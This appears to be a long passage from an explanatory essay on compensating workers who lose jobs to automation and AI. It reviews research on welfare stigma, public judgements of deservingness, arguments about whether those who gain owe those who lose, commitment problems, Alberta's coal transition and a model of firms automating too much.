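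These effects are small next to the 25% and 59% of households that did not report their benefits. They may understate the shame, because people who were too ashamed to claim are missing from the data. But people who hide a benefit from an interviewer still keep the money, and they might not be willing to give it up. For the town with two stable outcomes, the finding supports the idea that shame falls as claims rise, but the slope is gentle, with no sign of a sudden collapse in the norm.

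Celhay and colleagues also point out that people who are embarrassed about a benefit are less likely to talk about it, so their neighbours learn less about who qualifies and how to apply. Shame may therefore be the cause of some of the apparent ignorance about benefits.

### Which programmes people find shameful

In 2024 and 2025, Lasky-Fink and colleagues asked 4,376 American adults about one of seven programmes each. They distinguished four kinds of stigma: a low opinion of claimants, shame at being a claimant, the expectation that others will look down on claimants, and the expectation of bad treatment by officials. Shame at being a claimant was most strongly linked to unwillingness to apply. Among people on low incomes, the share willing to apply was 19 percentage points lower when this shame was one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average person and someone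 more ashamed than five people in six).

This figure is much larger than the one from the letters, but a letter changes a person's shame only a little, while the survey compares people whose feelings differ a great deal. Those people may also differ in other ways. For example, someone who dislikes government programmes may report both more shame and less interest in applying, although the link held after the researchers allowed for political ideology. The respondents were also predicting what they would do, and some who said they would turn down the money might in fact take it.

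Stigma was lowest for Social Security, the public pension that people of all incomes receive. Among programmes for the poor, it was highest for cash assistance and rental aid and lowest for Medicaid, the public health insurance. The tax credit carried less stigma than cash assistance or rental aid, which helps reconcile the results of the California experiments with those of the experiments on rent.

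In a separate experiment, Lasky-Fink and colleagues showed 4,000 people pairs of imaginary programmes with randomly chosen features and asked which would carry more stigma. Several of the results bear on how to compensate displaced workers:

- Respondents were 4 to 5 points more likely to pick a programme as the more stigmatised if it was only for families with incomes up to $10,000, compared with a limit of $58,000. Compensation need not have a low income limit.
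- They were 1.9 points less likely to say they would be ashamed of help in kind than of cash they could spend freely. Compensation normally takes the form of cash.
- Programmes with more unemployed recipients carried more stigma. A scheme for people who have just lost their jobs would have many of them, at least at the start.
- Conservatives were 3.7 points less likely to say they would be ashamed of a programme with demanding paperwork and conditions, while liberals were 3.2 points more likely to. Simpler forms may therefore make claiming easier and, for some people, more embarrassing.

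The same research found that people with a low opinion of claimants were considerably more willing to support work requirements and demands for documents. This is another reason not to treat shame and paperwork as entirely separate. Even a worker who feels no shame may have to complete forms that exist partly because others think badly of claimants.

Some economists think shame can be useful because it may deter people who do not really need the money, leaving more for those who do. Manchester and Mumford tested this in *How Costly is Welfare Stigma?* with a model of how American families choose between work and various benefits. They estimated that the psychological burden of food assistance was at least as large as the burden on families' time, but that the stigma was not distributed in a way that would screen out families with less need.

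Using shame to screen claimants would suit compensation even less, because the people who have lost most may feel the most shame, as the reluctance of Pelc's higher-status respondents suggests. A skilled worker who has lost a well-paid job and a respected position may be owed the largest payment but be the least willing to ask for it.

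## When a payment counts as a handout

Displaced workers who overcome their embarrassment about claiming compensation can still receive only what other people have agreed to pay. In a democracy, that depends on voters, most of whom still have jobs and would bear part of the cost. If voters see a payment as a handout, they are likely to keep it small, attach conditions or vote against it.

Voters may support a payment because they think the recipient has a fair claim to help, which researchers call deservingness, or because they think somebody owes the recipient money. Often only one of these reasons applies. A family whose house is destroyed by lightning deserves help, although nobody owes them a new house. If a driver dents a rich woman's car, the driver owes her the repair even though she needs no help. Most experiments on automation measure whether voters want to help, but compensation,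 strictly speaking, also requires voters to believe that somebody owes the worker money.

### Five criteria of deservingness

In 2000 the sociologist Wim van Oorschot proposed five criteria by which the public judges people who ask for support:

- Control: people seem more deserving if they could not have prevented their hardship.
- Need: they seem more deserving the worse off they are.
- Identity: they seem more deserving if they resemble the person judging them.
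- Attitude: they seem more deserving if they are grateful and undemanding.
- Reciprocity: they seem more deserving if they have contributed to society in the past, or are trying to now.

Suppose three accounts clerks are out of work. Dana's employer replaced her with software, Eric's employer laid him off in a recession, and Fay quit because the job bored her. All three are 45, live in the same town, have no savings and have paid taxes for twenty years. They differ mainly in how much control they had over losing their jobs, and voters would probably want to give Fay the least. *The deserving and the undeserving* (Fink et al., 2023) similarly contrasts a woman whose employer goes bankrupt with a man who quits a job he dislikes, though the two also differ in age.

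Dana and Eric count as equally deserving because neither caused their job loss. This makes it harder to justify any scheme that would pay Dana more because she lost her job to automation. Her need may last longer, since Eric's employer may hire again after the recession. But voters may also think Dana should have anticipated the software and learned to do other work.

The attitude criterion is even harder to reconcile with compensation. People seem more deserving when they are grateful, but few people are grateful when somebody repays a debt. If Dana insists that the winners owe her $15,000 a year, she may get less sympathy than if she asked for help. A wage buyout has a related problem, because a worker who accepts one has chosen to give up her job. Voters who overlook the bargain may see her as another Fay.

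### One factory closure with six causes

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, tested whether the cause of a job loss affects what people want the government to do. In 2018 they showed 5,685 Americans a short news article about a garment factory. In most versions the factory was about to close, putting 900 jobs at risk, and an employee predicted that many workers would be unemployed and the rest would have to take lower-paid jobs.

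The researchers randomly varied the reason for the closure: new technology, a fall in demand, bad management, or a move of production abroad. The move was to France or Cambodia, and one of the two Cambodia versions also mentioned labour abuses in developing countries. A control group read about the factory's plans for the year, with no job losses. Everyone then chose whether the government should do nothing, give financial assistance to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict garment imports.

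In the control group, about 70% chose assistance, 19% chose to do nothing and 9% chose import restrictions. Readers of the closure stories were about half as likely to choose doing nothing, but nearly all of the shift was towards import restrictions. Bad management was the only cause that clearly raised support for assistance. Technology seemed to raise it a little, but the effect was borderline significant. Support for import restrictions rose to 14% when technology caused the closure, even though foreign competition had not, and to 29% when production moved to Cambodia.

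Di Tella and Rodrik also calculated each story's persuasion rate, which is the share of people it persuaded among those who would not otherwise have chosen assistance. If *c* is the share of the control group that chose assistance and *t* is the share of the story's readers who did, the rate is (*t* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). It was 18% for bad management, 10% for technology and 5% for a fall in demand. Only about 30% of people would not have chosen assistance anyway, so the rate for technology amounts to about three people in every hundred.

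Most respondents were willing to help people who lose their jobs, but they were little more willing when a machine was the cause. They could choose ordinary relief, such as unemployment benefit or training, but could not say that they wanted a larger payment for one cause than for another. Support for assistance fell when production moved abroad, but because respondents had to pick a single response, this may only mean that more people preferred import restrictions.

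The workers were equally blameless in every version, so the control criterion does not explain why bad management stood out. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that respondents did not want to reward the managers who had caused the closure, and import restrictions would have helped managers as well as workers. Respondents may instead have felt that the managers had wronged the workers, which would make the payment more like a debt.

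A Spanish study, *Automation versus openness*, gives some reason to prefer the explanation about managers. In one experiment, respondents compared pairs of imaginary unemployed people and chose which of them should receive something like a basic income. People who had lost their jobs to technology seemed no more or less deserving than those who had lost them to offshoring or bad management. If voters considered victims of bad management more deserving, this comparison should have shown it. Spaniards may judge differently from Americans, however.

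In the study's other experiment, respondents did not want more redistribution when robots replaced a firm's workers than when foreign workers did. They were also less supportive of the government preventing replacement by robots.

### Blame for the worker and responsibility for the firm

Werfel, Witko and Heinrich (2022), in *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, asked Americans about an imaginary worker and randomly varied whether technology, a foreign worker or a domestic worker had replaced this person. Respondents thought the displaced worker less at fault if the replacement was technology or a foreign worker, and these judgements helped to explain their support for unemployment benefits.

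This comparison probably makes workers who lose jobs to technology look unusually blameless. When an employer replaces one domestic worker with another, people may suspect that the first was bad at the job. They have less reason to suspect this of someone laid off in a recession. The experiment suggests that voters would blame Dana less than a clerk whose boss preferred another clerk, but it does not suggest that they would favour her over Eric.

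Di Tella and Rodrik had compared the closure stories with a story in which nobody lost a job, so their results combined the effect of job losses with the effect of what caused them. Ladreit (2022) isolated the effect of the cause more cleanly in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, a working paper from Bocconi University in Milan. She surveyed 2,977 Americans who matched the population in age, income, education and other respects. All of them read about a company that was laying off many of its workers, but only some learned that machines would take over the work.

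When the article gave no cause, close to 75% of respondents supported retraining, and a similar share supported financial assistance. Mentioning machines did not detectably change support for either policy, or for tariffs, limits on immigration, or taxes and regulation for firms. The sample was large enough that a big effect would probably have been detected.

Respondents also considered losing a job to a machine no more unfair than losing it for an unstated reason. Ladreit then asked them to choose whether firms are justified in replacing people with robots if they get better work at lower cost, or whether there should be limits on how many jobs firms can replace. Among respondents who were given no cause for the job loss, 35.7% chose the first. Reading about machines raised this share by 4.2 percentage points.

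Ladreit takes this as evidence that people see automation as fair enough, which helps explain why they do not demand more help for its victims. But about 60% of those who read about machines still preferred limits. They may have disliked automation but seen it as no worse than other causes of job loss.

When Ladreit gave respondents no cause for the layoffs, 84% said that firms should probably or definitely be responsible for helping the workers. More than 70% said the same of the government, 64% of the workers themselves and 56% of charities and similar groups. Pelc's respondents were also more willing to accept a monthly cheque from their former employer than from the government. Voters may therefore be less likely to see a payment as a handout if it comes from the employer, although they may simply prefer not to pay for it themselves.

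Self-interest may explain some of the indifference to machines. Reading about automation made Ladreit's respondents more pessimistic about technology's effect on American workers, but not about its effect on their own jobs. She ran the survey in August and September 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

### Threatened workers who want strict conditions

*Automation and public support for workfare* (Im and Komp-Leukkunen, 2021) found that workers in jobs that machines could do can be harsher than other workers toward people who have already lost such jobs. Workfare means attaching conditions and penalties to benefits to push people back into work. The paper used a 2016 survey of 4,228 employed people in 22 countries, most of them European, which asked what should happen to the benefits of an unemployed person who turns down a lower-paid job. Answers ran from 1 (keep all of them)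 to 4 (lose all of them) and averaged 2.36.

People in more routine occupations supported larger cuts, but the average effect was small, at about 0.3 points between the least and most routine occupations. The pattern varied widely between countries. Where unemployment had risen over the previous decade, as in Spain and Italy, people in the most routine jobs were much stricter than people in the least routine ones. They were more lenient in Germany and Poland, where unemployment had fallen.

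Im and Komp-Leukkunen attribute this to fear of losing status. They cite research showing that most routine workers keep their jobs but lose social standing as demand for their kind of work declines. To feel more secure, these workers may distinguish themselves from the unemployed by stressing how hard they work. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure this fear. Another possible explanation is that routine workers in Spain and Italy had taken pay cuts and expected others to do the same.

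Conditions like these undo compensation. If Dana earned $50,000 a year and can now find only a job that pays $30,000, a workfare rule would penalise her for refusing the job and leave her to bear the $20,000 loss if she took it. According to a summary by IFOW, a British research institute, Im and Komp-Leukkunen think compensation alone will not be enough and governments will also need to protect workers' status and dignity.

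### American opinion on AI and jobs

Polls from 2026 suggest that fear of losing work to machines is now common. *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll published in June. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, who on the whole expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. People who expect this already accept much of the case for compensation, since they believe AI will produce gains that workers will not share through employment.

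The largest of these surveys, CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), compared 79 economic policies as possible remedies. CSAIP is an American group that wants to spread the gains from AI widely. Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy, then chose to support or oppose it, with no undecided option. Supporters outnumbered opponents for 61 of the policies, and the 12 most popular each led by at least 40 percentage points.

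Policies on jobs and training had significantly more support than policies on income support, taxation or shared ownership. The reciprocity criterion would explain this, because a person in training is visibly trying to contribute, while a person who receives a cheque may not be. The criterion might also explain why Ladreit found cash and retraining about equally popular, since her respondents did not have to read an argument against cash first.

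However, CSAIP's income-support category includes the general safety net, which helps people whatever the cause of their hardship, so the results do not show that voters would rather retrain displaced workers than compensate them. CSAIP also reports strong support for compensating workers affected by AI automation, and for making AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause. Voters may be more willing to pay for a particular loss than to guarantee everyone an income, as long as they can see who caused the loss. But CSAIP warns that a popular policy may still be too small for the problem, and that some larger policies would be hard to win support for.

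### The argument that somebody owes compensation

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought people harmed by progress had a strong claim on the government. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he doubted that better methods of production often hurt workers as a whole, even temporarily, but noted that they almost always put some particular group out of work. He wrote that legislators could have no more legitimate concern than the interests of people "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity". He thought legislators should slow the spread of machinery if it ever became fast enough to seriously reduce the money available to employ workers.

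Mill did not say in this passage that the victims should receive cash, or how much. But his remark suggests an argument for a debt:

1. A machine causes particular workers a serious loss.
2. Other people gain more from the machine than those workers lose.
3. The workers did not bring the loss on themselves, agree to it, or receive anything in return for bearing it.
4. When people gain from a change that imposes a serious loss on others in this way, the people who gain owe compensation to the people who lose.

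It follows that those who gain from the machine owe the workers compensation. The experiments suggest that most people accept part of this argument, since they do not blame displaced workers for losing their jobs. Critics mostly dispute the claim that workers received nothing in return and the general principle that winners owe losers.

The American economist Steven Landsburg attacked both in a 2008 *New York Times* column, *What to Expect When You're Free Trading*. His reasoning about trade applies equally to machines. He asked whether a customer who finds cheaper shampoo on the internet has to compensate the local pharmacist. The pharmacist loses through no fault of his own, yet hardly anyone thinks the customer owes him money. The general principle therefore seems false, at least for small losses.

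Landsburg also argued that anyone who loses a job to trade has benefited from trade since birth. If the world owes such people something for the downside, he asked, "what do you owe the world for enjoying the upside?" On this view, displaced workers received their compensation in advance, through cheap goods made possible by other people's job losses.

People often make a similar point by asking who paid the blacksmiths when cars replaced horses. Nobody did, and people today are far richer as a result. It might seem unfair to compensate office workers for a loss that blacksmiths had to bear alone, especially since office workers have enjoyed the benefits of cars all their lives.

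### Replies to the shampoo and the blacksmiths

The shampoo example shows that a single customer owes nothing, but Mill was writing about legislators. A government that lets employers replace workers freely, because the country as a whole gains, might owe something to the people who lose. This version of the principle also fits the widget example better, since a million buyers there each gain only $19 a year. But it covers too much. If internet shops put every pharmacist out of business, the government would owe them compensation too, so a scheme for automation alone would be hard to justify.

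The blacksmiths may have been owed compensation even though nobody paid them. Governments also failed to compensate many workers injured in early factories, and that was not a good reason to leave later workers without compensation.

The claim that workers have already benefited is stronger, but it depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose 100 machines like the widget maker's arrive in a country of a million people. Each machine displaces 1,000 workers, who each lose $15,000 a year after counting the value of their free time. Competition passes the savings from each machine on to everyone as lower prices, worth $19 a year per person.

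Everyone then gains $1,900 a year from cheaper goods. The 100,000 displaced workers, one person in ten, also lose $15,000 a year, which leaves them $13,100 worse off. Landsburg is right that the displaced have benefited from other people's losses, but in this example the benefit covers only about an eighth of their own loss. If each of the million people paid $1,500 a year into a fund, it could repay every displaced worker in full and still leave everyone $400 a year ahead.

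Counting benefits that built up over centuries would change the numbers, since a modern office worker who loses her job may still live much better than she would have in a world without machines. But this is also true of people who keep their jobs, so it does not explain why she should bear so much more of the cost of the latest improvement than they do.

### Scale, speed and missing insurance

Another objection is that most displaced workers recover. In *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), ITIF, an American think tank that favours rapid innovation, criticises three scholars for treating displacement as final. It replies that workers move into other jobs and average incomes rise. If Dana finds an equally good job after three months, she has lost only three months' pay and perhaps some peace of mind, so the debt to her is correspondingly small.

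How quickly she recovers depends partly on how many firms adopt the software. If only her employer does, other firms in town may still need clerks, but if every firm does within two years, she has to change occupation at the same time as all the other clerks. A blacksmith could learn to repair cars, but a machine that does many kinds of work may also reduce hiring in the jobs that displaced workers would have moved to.

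Slower automation leaves fewer people to compensate, because an occupation can shrink without anyone losing a job. Im and Komp-Leukkunen cite studies from Switzerland, Germany and Britain in which routine occupations declined mainly because fewer people entered them. Suppose careers last 40 years, so that one-fortieth of the original clerks retire each year. If machines halve the number of clerks over 20 years, retirement accounts for the whole decline, provided that firms hire nobody new. If the same decline takes five years, retirement removes only 12.5% of the original clerks, and another 37.5% lose their jobs.

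These replies weaken the comparison with the blacksmiths, but they make a stronger case that Dana needs help than that she is owed compensation. A deep recession also puts many people out of work at once, and Eric would find it just as hard to get a new job. If scale and speed are the reasons for helping Dana, they also justify helping Eric, through unemployment benefits that become more generous when jobs are scarce.

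The lack of insurance gives Dana a more specific claim. Hicks's hard-boiled observer would say that she should have allowed for the risk, but she probably could not have bought insurance against it. Private insurers are reluctant to offer such policies because workers who knew their jobs were in danger would be the most eager to buy them, and insured workers would have less reason to retrain. A single new program could also produce thousands of claims at once.

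Dana could have saved money or changed occupation instead, but a warning may not be enough to make people do this. When the economists Golin and Rauh gave workers information about the risk of losing a job to automation, the workers became more likely to say they would join a union, but not more likely to plan to retrain or switch occupations.

A government could provide the missing insurance by requiring everyone to contribute. In the country with 100 machines, each person has a one-in-ten chance of losing $15,000 a year, so the fair premium is $1,500. People could pay this out of the $1,900 they gain from lower prices, and many would probably agree to it before they knew whose jobs would disappear. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, by Robert Litan, proposes a form of insurance for workers.

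Insurance largely avoids the dispute about the blacksmiths, because a worker who has paid premiums can claim without proving that the winners wronged her or owe her anything. Voters should also be less likely to see it as a handout, since claimants have contributed. But if everyone pays the same premium, an owner who has made a fortune from automation contributes no more than a clerk who is about to lose her job to it.

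## Why those who gain have reason to keep the gains

The owners who gain most from automation could afford much more than an equal premium, but they have reasons besides selfishness not to pay. Some would go out of business if they paid, and some of the gains go to people who are hard to tax.

### Hoarding, ordinary profit and waiting for others

People hoard a gain when they keep all of it even though they could compensate the losers and still be better off than before. Suppose a widget maker with no competitors replaces its workers with machines, leaves its price unchanged and saves $19,000 a year on each job. The owner could pay every displaced worker $15,000 and still gain $4,000 per job, so paying them nothing would be hoarding.

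Ordinary profit is the minimum an owner must earn for it to be worth keeping money in the business. If ten widget makers buy the same machine and competition forces them to pass the whole saving on to customers, the owners earn only ordinary profit and have no gain to keep.

Other owners might be willing to share, but only if their competitors do too. If one of the ten firms pays its displaced workers $15,000 each, it spends $16,000 a year to produce what its rivals produce for $1,000, and it soon goes out of business. A willing owner might gladly vote for a law that makes all ten firms pay and lets them raise their prices to cover the cost. A hoarder would vote against any such law, but both owners keep their gains until somebody proposes one.

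Customers may also wait for each other to contribute. If one of the million widget buyers sends $15 of her $19 gain to the thousand displaced workers, each worker receives 1.5 cents.

### Promises that are hard to believe

The argument that winners will keep their gains has four premises:

1. The gain arrives only after the machine is in use, so until then the winners can offer little more than a promise.
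2. Once the gain has arrived, sharing it makes the winners poorer.
3. Nothing forces the winners to keep their promise.
4. The workers cannot pressure them into keeping it, because the business no longer needs their work.

If all this is true, winners who care only about their own income will break their promise to compensate workers, and workers who foresee this will not believe them. Economists call this a commitment problem.

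Suppose the widget maker without competitors offers each worker $17,000 a year for life in exchange for accepting the machine. A worker who needs $15,000 to be as well off as before would gain $2,000 a year, and so would the owner. While the workers still make the widgets, they can stop production by striking. Once the machine makes them, a strike costs the owner nothing, and breaking the promise saves $17,000 a year per worker. Workers who expect the owner to break the promise would do better to fight the machine from the start. This commitment problem can therefore prevent a Pareto improvement.

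Companies can sometimes be forced to keep a promise to compensate workers, because a worker with a signed contract can go to court. An employer that plans to automate a second factory also has a reason to treat workers at the first one well. But a company can go bankrupt, and most employers can dismiss people without negotiating such a contract. Governments are harder to bind, since a new legislature can usually repeal what an old one passed.

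Winners could avoid the problem by paying in advance, but this is expensive. Paying a thousand workers $17,000 a year for 20 years comes to $340 million, ignoring interest, and the owner would need the money before the machine had saved any. *Buy-in for Buyouts* (Arel-Bundock and Pelc, 2023) describes a 1985 proposal to replace American farm subsidies with payments that would end after six years. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost $51 billion over the first three years, and Republicans rejected it as too expensive. Continuing the subsidies cost $25.8 billion in the first year.

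Canada had more success with its wine growers, who lost their protection under a 1988 trade agreement with the United States. The government paid them $8,100 for each acre of low-quality vines they pulled out, and the owners of over 70% of vineyards in British Columbia accepted. The growers received a fixed sum for a single act, so they had little need to trust later governments.

### How a majority can change sides

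Voters face a commitment problem too, even if they are well informed and perfectly rational. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) explains why with an example about lower tariffs. The same numbers work for a law that permits driverless trucks.

Suppose 100 people vote on the law. Forty of them know they will gain 0.2 each (say, a fifth of a year's income). Of the other sixty, twenty will gain 0.2 each and forty will lose 0.2 each, but nobody knows who will gain and who will lose. The total gain is 60 × 0.2 = 12 and the total loss is 40 × 0.2 = 8. The net gain is 4, or 0.04 per person, so the law passes the Kaldor-Hicks test.

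Each of the sixty uncertain voters has an expected gain of (20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) / 60, or about −0.067, so all sixty vote against the law and it fails. If it had passed, sixty people would have found that they had gained, including twenty who had voted against it, and that majority would have wanted to keep it.

Compensation ought to solve this. If each of the sixty winners pays 0.133, the forty losers get back everything they lost and each winner keeps 0.067. An uncertain voter then has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.067 and otherwise breaks even, so all 100 people should support the law.

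But once the law is in force, the sixty winners know who they are. They are a majority, and each can save 0.133 by voting to cancel the compensation. If the uncertain voters foresee this, they again expect to lose 0.067, and they vote against the law. Fernandez and Rodrik warned that the later majority might have a reason to break any compensation agreement, though they did not work out a scheme themselves.

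They also saw why mistaken rejections tend to last. If voters accept a change and most of them lose, they find out and can reverse it, but if they reject a change, nobody learns who would have gained. In South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, businesses opposed freer trade until authoritarian governments imposed it, and later became its strongest defenders.

*Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on an earlier article of the same title, points out that a reform encourages people to move into the activities that benefit from it, and they then vote to keep it. This helps the reform last but probably doesn't help compensation, because everyone who moves joins the group that would have to pay for it.

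An employer can usually install a machine without a vote, so the sixty uncertain people cannot block it and nobody has to promise them anything. Voters consider compensation only after the machine is installed, when the winners may already be a majority.

If most people lose, however, the majority will want compensation. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, thirty people gain 0.3 each and seventy lose 0.067 each. The seventy could vote to tax the thirty enough to cover their own losses, and the thirty would still keep about half of their gain. Displaced workers may therefore have the least political power when there are few of them, which is also when they would be cheapest to compensate.

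### Public support for breaking the promise

Arel-Bundock and Pelc studied whether real voters would make such a promise and whether they would keep it. They ran three online surveys, each with 2,000 American adults. Their examples were industries that block useful reforms, and none involved workers who had lost their jobs to machines.

In the main example, respondents read that coal causes illnesses that cost Americans $309 billion a year, that lobbying keeps the coal plants open, and that closing them would require $80 billion in compensation. In another, the tax software industry was blocking a reform that would have the government fill in people's tax forms automatically. It would save $2 billion a year and require $10 billion in compensation. The researchers randomly varied whether the money would go to companies or to workers.

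Among people who did not choose the neutral midpoint, 61% supported compensation in the coal example and just over 50% did in the tax example. Support for the coal payment was about 0.7 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale when the money went to workers.

Some respondents also read an argument against compensation. A warning that the government would play too large a role in the economy had no clear effect on support. A warning that other groups would start blocking reforms in the hope of a payout reduced support only in the coal example. When people explained their opposition in their own words, one asked whether anybody had compensated the blacksmiths, and the most common reason was that the recipients did not deserve the money.

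In a follow-up survey, people again ranked deservingness as the top reason for opposing the payments. The leading reason for coal was that industries that harm society do not deserve taxpayers' money, and for tax software it was that industries that block beneficial reforms do not deserve it. Few displaced workers have harmed society or blocked such reforms, so voters may object less to paying them.

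The researchers also asked people to imagine that the coal industry had agreed to close its plants in return for payments over five years. The plants close and public health improves, but after two years a new government stops the payments, saying the industry does not deserve any more. Of those who gave a non-neutral answer, 43% approved of breaking the promise, compared with exactly 50% in the equivalent tax software example.

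Most people with an opinion therefore wanted the government to keep its promise to the coal industry. Arel-Bundock and Pelc emphasise that a majority of all respondents, including neutral ones, did not object to breaking either promise. A politician who stopped the payments would anger many voters, but probably not most.

People who were keener to close the coal plants were also more likely to approve of stopping the payments afterwards, so the strongest supporters of such a deal may be the least likely to keep it. But the link was weak, as support for the reform, party and style of moral reasoning together explained only about 3% of the variation in people's answers. The question was also about payments to an industry, and voters might be more reluctant to cut off workers.

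### Alberta's coal workers

The Canadian province of Alberta made similar promises to workers before its government changed. In November 2015 its left-leaning government announced that the province would stop generating electricity from coal by 2030. *Workers Perspectives on Alberta’s Coal Transition Program* (2025), a study from the Labour Education Centre, a Canadian union body, reports that the government then agreed to pay three power companies C$1.36 billion over 14 years, using revenue from a carbon tax on large industrial emitters. The government wanted to reassure investors, who might otherwise have taken their money elsewhere. The agreements included no programme for workers.

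Alberta's unions had worked out what they wanted from a transition away from coal well before the government took office. They held meetings in the coal towns, brought ministers to listen, and published detailed proposals. In 2017 the government created a C$40 million fund for workers. Researchers expected about 2,890 layoffs, so the fund came to roughly C$14,000 per laid-off worker.

Workers could receive up to 75% of their previous earnings, including unemployment insurance, for up to 45 weeks while they looked for a job. Those aged 53 or over with ten years at the same company could receive this for up to 72 weeks before they retired. The job-search payments stopped when a worker found a permanent full-time job, even one that paid much less than the mine, so the programme did not compensate workers for a permanent fall in wages.

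A conservative government won Alberta's 2019 election and began to dismantle the province's carbon pricing. Roy Milne, the president of a miners' union branch, told Dembicki (2019), in *Alberta Created a Way to Help Fossil Fuel Workers*, that approvals had stopped for several months and that people who applied in the spring had only recently begun to receive money. The mayor of Hanna, a coal town, said it was easy for the new government to say "We didn't create this problem".

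Arel-Bundock and Pelc wrote in 2023 that compensation for Alberta's coal workers was still in doubt, but the programme survived. According to the Government of Alberta's *Support for Albertans affected by coal phase out*, workers can apply until 28 February 2027, and existing recipients will get all the support that officials have approved. Arel-Bundock and Pelc add that Ontario, whose earlier phase-out was the model for Alberta's, kept its commitment to coal workers after closing its last coal plant in 2014.

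In 2025 the Labour Education Centre's researchers interviewed 38 former workers or their partners, all from households that had used the programme. Twenty-three of the workers had new jobs, seven had fully retired and four were unemployed. Many of those with new jobs earned less than before. Moghaddas (2026), in *Workers Perspectives on Alberta’s Coal Workers Transition Program*, notes that people aged about 45 to 54 struggled most because they felt too young to retire and too old to retrain. The researchers found many participants through personal contacts, so these numbers may not be typical.

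The government was late to fulfil its promise to the workers but largely kept it. The bigger problem was how little it had promised them. The companies secured 34 times as much. They had lost expensive power plants, so the ratio alone does not prove that the division was unfair. But the companies could negotiate before the closures, while the workers had to campaign for a share afterwards.

### Competing firms that automate too much

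When each employer decides for itself whether to automate, competition can make it expensive to hold back. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which firms replace so many workers that the owners lose too. Each firm keeps everything it saves on wages. The displaced workers spend less, which reduces sales throughout the industry, but each firm considers only its own share of that loss.

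Suppose an industry has ten firms with 1,000 jobs each, and every job pays $20,000 a year. A machine can do a job for $6,000, which saves $14,000. Each firm also has to reorganise its work around the machines, and this costs more for every additional job it automates. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each displaced worker therefore spends $7,000 less on those products, which reduces each firm's sales by $700.

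Let *s* be the saving and *ℓ* the lost spending for each job automated, and let *N* be the number of firms. If a firm has automated a share *a* of its jobs, installing the next machine costs *ka*. A firm acting alone counts only its own share of the lost spending, so it automates until *ka* = *s* − *ℓ*/*N*. Firms deciding together would count all of it and stop at *ka* = *s* − *ℓ*. With *k* at $20,000, a firm acting alone automates 66.5% of its jobs, but the firms would earn the most in total if they all stopped at 35%.

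The table gives one firm's yearly profit compared with its profit if nobody automated.

| | The other nine automate 35% | The other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | $1.2 million higher | $0.8 million lower |
| This firm automates 66.5% | $2.2 million higher | $0.2 million higher |

Each firm earns about $1 million more by automating 66.5%, whatever the other nine do. All ten therefore do so, and each gains $0.2 million instead of the $1.2 million it would have gained if all had held back. The industry also displaces 6,650 workers instead of 3,500. Every owner can foresee this, but none can prevent it by holding back alone.

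Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that bargaining would not solve the problem. In their example of ten firms, if workers negotiate severance pay, their employer automates less, but nine-tenths of the lost sales still fall on the other firms, which take no part in the negotiation. If the firms agree with each other to limit automation, each profits by breaking the agreement. They cannot easily check how much work their rivals have automated, and by the time they find out, it may be too late to undo it. If six of the ten made an agreement, those six would still automate 49% of their jobs, and the other four would carry on as before.

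Voluntary profit-sharing fails for a similar reason. When a firm gives its workers a dollar, they spend 50 cents of it on the industry's products, and the firm receives a tenth of that, or five cents, in sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task would fully correct the firms' incentives.

The model's basic version assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half of their wage savings on those products, the excess automation in this example would disappear. The model also leaves out other industries, which may hire more people when owners spend or invest the money there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas nevertheless expect that a model with many industries would show a larger problem, because layoffs in one would reduce sales in the others.

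Another objection is that the calculation of the total loss counts only profits and wages, and so leaves out what customers gain from lower prices. In the basic model, firms produce the same quantity of goods however many workers they replace, and weaker demand lowers the price. Customers pay less for the same goods, so part of what the firms lose is a gain to their customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a version of this problem when they discuss AI that also raises output.

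The result also depends on displaced workers staying poorer. If they soon earn as much as before, firms automate the right amount, and if they earn more, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that displaced workers usually suffer large and lasting losses. They suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, but accept that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce this pattern.

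The model is therefore weak evidence that the economy as a whole will automate too much. Its account of why firms do not voluntarily share the gains is more convincing, because it depends on fewer assumptions. Even if automation is entirely efficient, a firm that compensates the workers it replaces has higher costs than a competitor that does not.

### Whether governments would support people they do not need

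Workers who cannot bargain with their employers can still turn to the government, but pessimists argue that this protection may weaken too. Governments have needed ordinary people to produce goods, pay taxes and serve in the army, so they have had practical reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If machines met all of these needs, a government could neglect most of its population with little harm to itself.

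Pessimists often compare this future to life in countries that depend on oil revenue. Equatorial Guinea has earned a great deal from oil while much of its population has remained poor. Its rulers can collect the oil money without a productive workforce.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It taxes oil companies heavily and provides generous public services, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Kuwait and Qatar, which are not full democracies, also support their citizens generously, though they depend little on those citizens' labour. They treat the migrants who do most of the work far less well. In those countries, how well the state treats people seems to depend more on citizenship than on whether the economy needs their labour.

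Another reason for optimism is that rich democracies spend large sums on pensioners. Most pensioners no longer work, but they vote, which is part of why they receive this support. Support would also take a smaller share of national income if automation made a country much richer. Giving everyone $20,000 a year takes 40% of national income when the average income is $50,000, but 4% when it is $500,000.

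Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether people could keep their political power after losing their economic power. Pensioners keep political power without working, but pessimists reply that pensioners live in countries where most voters still work, and that elites often extended the vote because they feared strikes and revolts. A government with automated factories and an automated police force would have less to fear from either. Optimists answer that courts, elections and habits of obeying the law can outlast the conditions that produced them.

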